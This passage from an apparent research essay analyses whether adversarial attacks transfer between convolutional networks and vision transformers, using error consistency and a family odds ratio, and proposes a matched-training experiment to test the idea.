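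The two families therefore differ only slightly in their use of these visible cues, and the difference nearly vanishes for CNNs with newer training. Part of the drop probably comes from ConvNeXt's transformer-like design. But if the remaining difference between attention and convolution strongly influenced which parts of an image networks rely on, we should still see its effect here.

### Do they make the same mistakes?

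Networks that use the same cues should find the same pictures difficult. Two accurate networks will agree on most pictures anyway, so researchers use error consistency, which measures agreement beyond what accuracy alone predicts. If networks i and j classify shares p_i and p_j of the pictures correctly, independent errors would make them both right or both wrong on a share

c_exp = p_i · p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j).

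With c_obs as the share on which this actually happens, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose network A gets 80 of 100 pictures right and network B gets 70 right. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If both are right on 65 pictures and both are wrong on 15, they agree on 80, and κ is (0.80 − 0.62)/0.38, or 0.47. κ can't reach 1 here because the networks differ in accuracy. Even if A got every picture right that B did, they would agree on only 90 pictures, and κ would be 0.74.

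Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied this measure to 16 CNNs in *Beyond accuracy*. They found that the CNNs, whatever their architecture, agreed with one another more than people did. Between CNNs and people, κ was close to zero for line drawings and for the texture-shape conflict images. A high κ doesn't prove that two networks work in the same way, since different methods can produce the same answers, but a κ of zero is better evidence that they work differently.

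Tuli and colleagues found that ViTs' errors were more consistent with people's than a ResNet's were, so the two families don't make identical errors. But the ResNet was closer to people on a finer measure that also records which wrong category was chosen. The study compared each family only with people, so it doesn't include a κ between a CNN and a transformer.

Any measure of similarity between the two families would need to be compared with the similarity within each family, which is high for CNNs. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 and found that, for most ImageNet pictures, either nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong. Different CNN architectures also learned the pictures in a similar order.

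There is indirect evidence that errors overlap heavily between families too. Jiang and colleagues averaged the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and a newer ResNet-50, which are 82.1%, 81.2% and 80.0% accurate on their own. The combination was 82.9% accurate. If the three made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. Mislabelled and ambiguous pictures must account for some of the shared errors, but the small gain makes it unlikely that each family is good at many pictures the other gets wrong.

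### From visible cues to small alterations

An attack within the usual size limit leaves outlines, parts and most of the visible texture intact, so two networks could rely on the same visible cues and still respond differently to an attack.

Kim and colleagues tested 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s and found no significant change in their preference between shape and texture. A shift from texture to shape is therefore probably not why attacks from slightly robust networks steer ViT so much more often. Relying on shape does not protect a network either. Naseer and colleagues found that CNNs and transformers trained on Stylized-ImageNet were both easier to attack than those trained on ordinary photographs.

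*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested the connection directly. It altered CIFAR-10 images until their texture had vanished and only some of their edges survived, while the ResNet-18 used to make them still classified every one correctly. A ViT did worse on these images than a second CNN, keeping a share of its normal accuracy that was 8 to 11 percentage points lower at all but the smallest alterations. The two networks therefore responded differently to a CNN's alterations, but the difference was the opposite of what we would expect if transformers rely more on shape.

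The cross-tests on photographs don't match the pattern of adversarial transfer either. Regions chosen with the older ResNet-50 scored 0.854 on DeiT-S, while regions chosen with DeiT-S scored only 0.758 on ResNet-50. Class-targeted attacks transfer better in the opposite direction, from transformer to CNN, when tested between ResNet-50 and ViT, which has nearly the same architecture as DeiT. If ViT resembles DeiT-S in this respect, it responds well to the regions ResNet-50 relies on, so its resistance to ResNet-50's attacks must have another cause.

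## What transfer experiment could settle the question?

The 2021 experiment measured how often adversarial images made with a CNN steer other CNNs and how often they steer transformers. It did not measure the same two rates for images made with a transformer. With all four rates, researchers can separate the effect of the source and destination models sharing an architecture family from the strength of the sources and the resistance of the destinations.

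### A ratio that cancels strength and resistance

Suppose class-targeted attacks transfer 60% of the time among CNNs, 10% from CNNs to transformers and 30% from transformers to CNNs. Whether these invented rates reflect a divide between the families depends on how often attacks transfer among transformers. If that rate is 50%, transformers are fairly easy to push toward a chosen class using attacks made on other transformers, but not using attacks made on CNNs. If it is only 3.1%, transformers are hard to push toward a chosen class with attacks from either family, and a divide isn't needed to explain the 10% rate from CNNs.

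An odds ratio puts a number on the difference:

family odds ratio = [odds(C→C′) · odds(T→T′)] / [odds(C→T) · odds(T→C)].

C and C′ are different CNNs, and T and T′ are different transformers. The odds of a transfer rate p are p/(1 − p). In the first case, the four odds are 1.5, 1, 0.111 and 0.429, so the ratio is 31.5. In the second case, the odds among transformers are only 0.032, and the ratio is 1.

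The ratio relies on the model that explained most of the asymmetry between ViT and the CNNs, in which the odds of a transfer are the source's strength times the destination's ease of steering times the overlap between the two. Each family's strength and ease of steering appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and only the overlaps remain. The square root of the ratio is easier to interpret, and since the ratio is 31.5, belonging to the same family multiplies the odds of a transfer by about 5.6.

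Because the formula multiplies the results for the two cross-family directions, it can't reveal a one-way overlap, such as CNNs using a subset of transformers' features. It is also unreliable when rates are close to 0 or 100%. If an attack succeeds on one image in 1,000, a second success doubles the odds.

### The family effect in published results

The tables of Liang and colleagues contain all four rates. They made images with both ResNet-50 and ViT and tried both sets on the same nine other CNNs and four other transformers. These are the average class-targeted rates for the ODI attack, in percent:

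| Source | On nine CNNs | On four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.0 | 24.2 |
| ViT | 19.3 | 41.7 |

The family odds ratio is about 18, so belonging to the same family multiplies the odds by about 4.3. ResNet-50 is the better source against CNNs, and ViT against transformers. Neither a difference in general strength between the two sources nor a general resistance of transformers can produce this pattern.

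The same split appears in the individual destinations: each of the 13 networks has higher odds for images from the source in its own family. The ratio of the odds for images from ResNet-50 to the odds for images from ViT is between 3.4 and 32 for the nine CNNs and between 0.16 and 0.69 for the four transformers.

Weak attacks are at most part of the explanation. Liang and colleagues ran eight attacks from both sources, and the ratio lies between 18 and 62. It is 58 for RDI, a basic attack, and 23 for their strongest one. Better attacks seem to shrink the family effect, but none of them brings the ratio near 1. The result also holds for sources other than ResNet-50 and ViT. With DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and LeViT added as sources, the five other pairings of a CNN with a transformer give ODI ratios of about 13 to 16.

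Attacking two source models at once provides a further check. With the strongest attack, images made with ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 steered five other CNNs 84% of the time on average and four transformers 40% of the time. Replacing Inception-v3 with LeViT left the rate on the same CNNs almost unchanged at 85% but raised the rate on the same transformers to 76%. Since the two pairs are about equally strong against CNNs, the second pair must be a better match for transformers.

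However, a ratio well above 1 can also appear among CNNs alone. Adversarial images made on ResNet-50 transfer especially well to VGG-16, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2, while those made on Inception-v3 transfer relatively better to Xception, Inception ResNet-v2 and Inception-v4. If we treat these two groups as families, with ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 as their sources, the ODI ratio is about 5. Choosing the groups after seeing the results inflates this figure, but networks can evidently form such groups even when all of them are convolutional.

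We also can't infer from the ratio of 18 why the families differ. Liang and colleagues used ready-made networks without matched training recipes. If the transformers share a style of training that the CNNs lack, that difference in training could have produced the same ratio. The comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT covers 13 destinations but depends on just two sets of source weights. Another ResNet-50 with newer training might match the transformers much better.

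### Seeds, recipes and architectures

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) came closest to a full experiment in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They attacked 69 ImageNet networks and tested the adversarial images from each on all the others. The networks included CNNs, transformers, hybrids and MLPs, all between 79 and 83% accurate. They used untargeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and counted only images that both networks in a pair had originally classified correctly.

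They also measured transfer between copies of one architecture that differed only in their random starting weights, in settings such as the learning rate, or in the whole training regime. The table converts their scores, which are logarithms, into typical transfer rates:

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 57% | 68% |
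| Training regime | 26% | 31% |
| Architecture (all 69 networks) | 15% | 15% |

The first row is the baseline missing from the 2021 experiment. Adversarial examples made for one copy of a network fool a separately trained copy about two thirds of the time under this attack, so random differences between training runs don't explain a transfer rate as low as 15%.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture creates more diversity than training does, but training also has a large effect in their results. On their logarithmic scale, changing only the training regime produces about two thirds of the drop from the first row to the last for ResNet-50, and about half of it for ViT-S. As they acknowledge, the last row also includes some differences in training, so it overstates the effect of architecture. The third row overstates the effect of training because it includes copies that learned without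 labels or from a billion extra images, which are more extreme differences than those among the 69 networks.

They then sorted the networks into ten groups by how well attacks transferred between them. ConvNeXt-T, a CNN without attention, was in the same group as Swin-T and Twins. DeiT and ViT-S shared a group with two MLPs that also have no attention. A ViT with 32×32 patches was grouped with CNNs such as RegNetX and HRNet. The networks' first layers, and whether they shrink their feature maps in stages, fit these groups about as well as attention does. But in a statistical model with 13 design properties, the basic type of architecture was still the best predictor of transfer.

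These results can't replace a class-targeted test on models with matched training. Hwang and colleagues averaged the two transfer directions for each pair of models, which hides how strong each model's attacks are and how well each model resists the other's.

### A proposed experiment

None of the studies covered here combines matched training, several networks per family and attacks in both directions. The design below is a proposal for such an experiment, not an established protocol.

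The experiment needs at least four architectures per family to make a chance result unlikely. The natural test is to reassign the family labels at random and check how often the resulting division produces a ratio at least as high as the true one. Six architectures can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten. Eight architectures can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, which lowers the chance to about 3%. Testing more images doesn't add divisions, so it can't make up for having too few architectures.

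The CNNs could be ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-T and one of the patch-based CNNs that Wang, Bai and colleagues built. The transformers could be DeiT-S, Swin-T, PiT and Twins. Two hybrids would fall between these families, such as ConViT and a network from Bai and colleagues that feeds the output of a ResNet-18 block into a small DeiT. The patch-based CNN should behave like the other CNNs if attention causes the family effect, and like a transformer if cutting the image into patches causes it.

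All ten architectures would train on the same ImageNet images, without distillation or extra data. They could share one recipe, since a ResNet-50 trained with DeiT-S's recipe reached 76.3% accuracy in Bai and colleagues' tests, compared with 76.8% for DeiT-S. But a shared recipe can put some architectures at a disadvantage. Switching ResNet-50 to the transformer's optimizer alone lowered its accuracy by a percentage point. The experiment should therefore use two recipes, one with Mixup and CutMix and one without, because these augmentations can make a model a much weaker source of transferable attacks.

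With three random seeds for each combination, the experiment would take 60 training runs. That is a lot, but Hwang and colleagues trained 74 ResNet-50 and ViT-S networks for their comparison.

Each network would then serve as a source for a simple and a strong class-targeted attack, at budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. Researchers would count only images that the source and destination both classify correctly before the attack and that the source assigns to the target class afterward. This last condition makes little difference in the published tables. ODI succeeded on ResNet-50 97.6% of the time and on ViT 87.6% of the time when each was the source, and correcting for the failures raises the ratio from about 18 to about 20. Zhang and colleagues also found that an attack's success on its own source is almost unrelated to how well it transfers between CNNs. The condition is still worth checking,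 because a source on which the attack often fails would look like one with unusual features.

Each destination model also needs two reference measurements: how often it outputs the target class on unaltered images, and how large a perturbation budget a direct attack needs to make it output that class.

Researchers could then calculate several odds ratios from the same table of results. Comparing CNNs with transformers under one recipe gives the family effect. Comparing networks from the two recipes within one family gives the recipe effect. Dividing the CNNs into two groups shows how large a ratio can get without a change of family. Researchers would need to exclude pairs with the same architecture from all these averages, because such pairs would make each family look more uniform than it is. There would be good evidence for an effect of architecture if the family ratio were clearly higher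 than the ratios within families, under both recipes and with the strongest attack.

Some of the networks and benchmarks for this experiment already exist. The matched ResNet-50 and DeiT-S that Bai and colleagues published would be enough for a pilot. *RobustART*, the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, could supply more networks, including copies of the same architecture trained with different techniques. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues generates its adversarial images only with ResNet-50 by default. Using one of its four transformers as the source would also measure transfer from a transformer.

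Researchers could also check whether standard measures of similarity between networks predict how well attacks transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025) tried this with centered kernel alignment (CKA) in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. A simple statistical model predicted the success of some transferred attacks with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data. All their networks were CNNs, and the CKA scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which leaves little variation to learn from.

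### Two tests of the features themselves

Class-targeted attacks depend on the destination's last layer as well as its features. A representation-targeted attack avoids the last layer, but the 2021 version lacked a baseline, and this made CLIP's scores nearly impossible to interpret. A corrected score would be

g = [cos(x + δ, x′) − cos(x, x′)] / [cos(x + δ*, x′) − cos(x, x′)].

Each cosine compares the destination's features for two images. Here x is the starting image, x′ is the target image, δ is the alteration made with the source, and δ* is an alteration made directly on the destination with the same budget. The score is 0 if δ brings the features of x no closer to those of x′, and 1 if it brings them as close as δ* does.

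CLIP's average cosine of 0.529 in 2021 shows how much this matters. Suppose the unaltered images had a cosine of 0.47, the average found for other photographs, and a direct attack reached 0.95, a value chosen for illustration. Then g would be only (0.529 − 0.47)/(0.95 − 0.47), or about 0.12.

The comparison should run in both directions, as in Klabunde and colleagues' retest of robust CNNs, which compared each pair of networks twice, once on images made with each network. Networks that differ only in seed would again provide the ceiling. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* used a crossed design of this kind on a small scale, with four CNNs, two seeds and both ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Adding a transformer to that design would be a good first step because it would take little compute.

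The other test measures whether one family can learn from the other's non-robust features. It extends the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network trains only on adversarial images labelled with their wrong target classes. Researchers would make one training set with a CNN and another with a transformer, train new networks from both families on each set, and test them on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues note that random labels let a little information from visible features leak through, so the labels should follow a fixed rule.

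This gives four accuracies, and the same odds ratio applies to them. The ratio cancels out the effect of transformers learning poorly from small datasets, which would otherwise look like an inability to use a CNN's features. The original test with five architectures measured only one of the four accuracies.

A success across families would show that transformers can learn a CNN's non-robust features when nothing else predicts the label, but not that they use these features after ordinary training, when many other features also predict it. If the training succeeded but the same images still failed to steer ordinary transformers' predictions, the families would probably differ in which features they prefer rather than in which they can detect.

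### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for the failure of 2021 make different predictions about these tests:

| Explanation | Family odds ratio | What should raise the rate from CNNs to transformers | Learning from the other family's relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture leads to different features | Stays high with matched recipes and strong attacks | Little except a change of architecture | Poor |
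| The attack is too weak | Falls toward 1 as attacks improve | A better attack on the same source | Good if a strong attack made the images |
| Training recipes differ | Falls toward 1 when the recipes match | Matching the recipes | Depends on the recipe, not the family |
| Transformers resist all attacks | About 1 | A larger budget | Good |
| The CNN source has a rough gradient | About 1 | A steadier gradient from the same weights | Equally good or poor for both families |

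The last two explanations both predict a ratio of about 1, but we can distinguish them using the direct attacks. If transformers are resistant, even a direct attack should need a larger budget on them than on CNNs. If the source is rough, its images should also transfer poorly to CNNs that are easy to steer with a direct attack.

Several explanations can be true at once, and the experiment could estimate how much each contributes. Effects that multiply the odds add up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if matching the training recipes lowered the family ratio from 18 to about 4, training would account for roughly half of the family effect on that scale. The remaining ratio of 4 would be no higher than the ratio between the two groups of CNNs.
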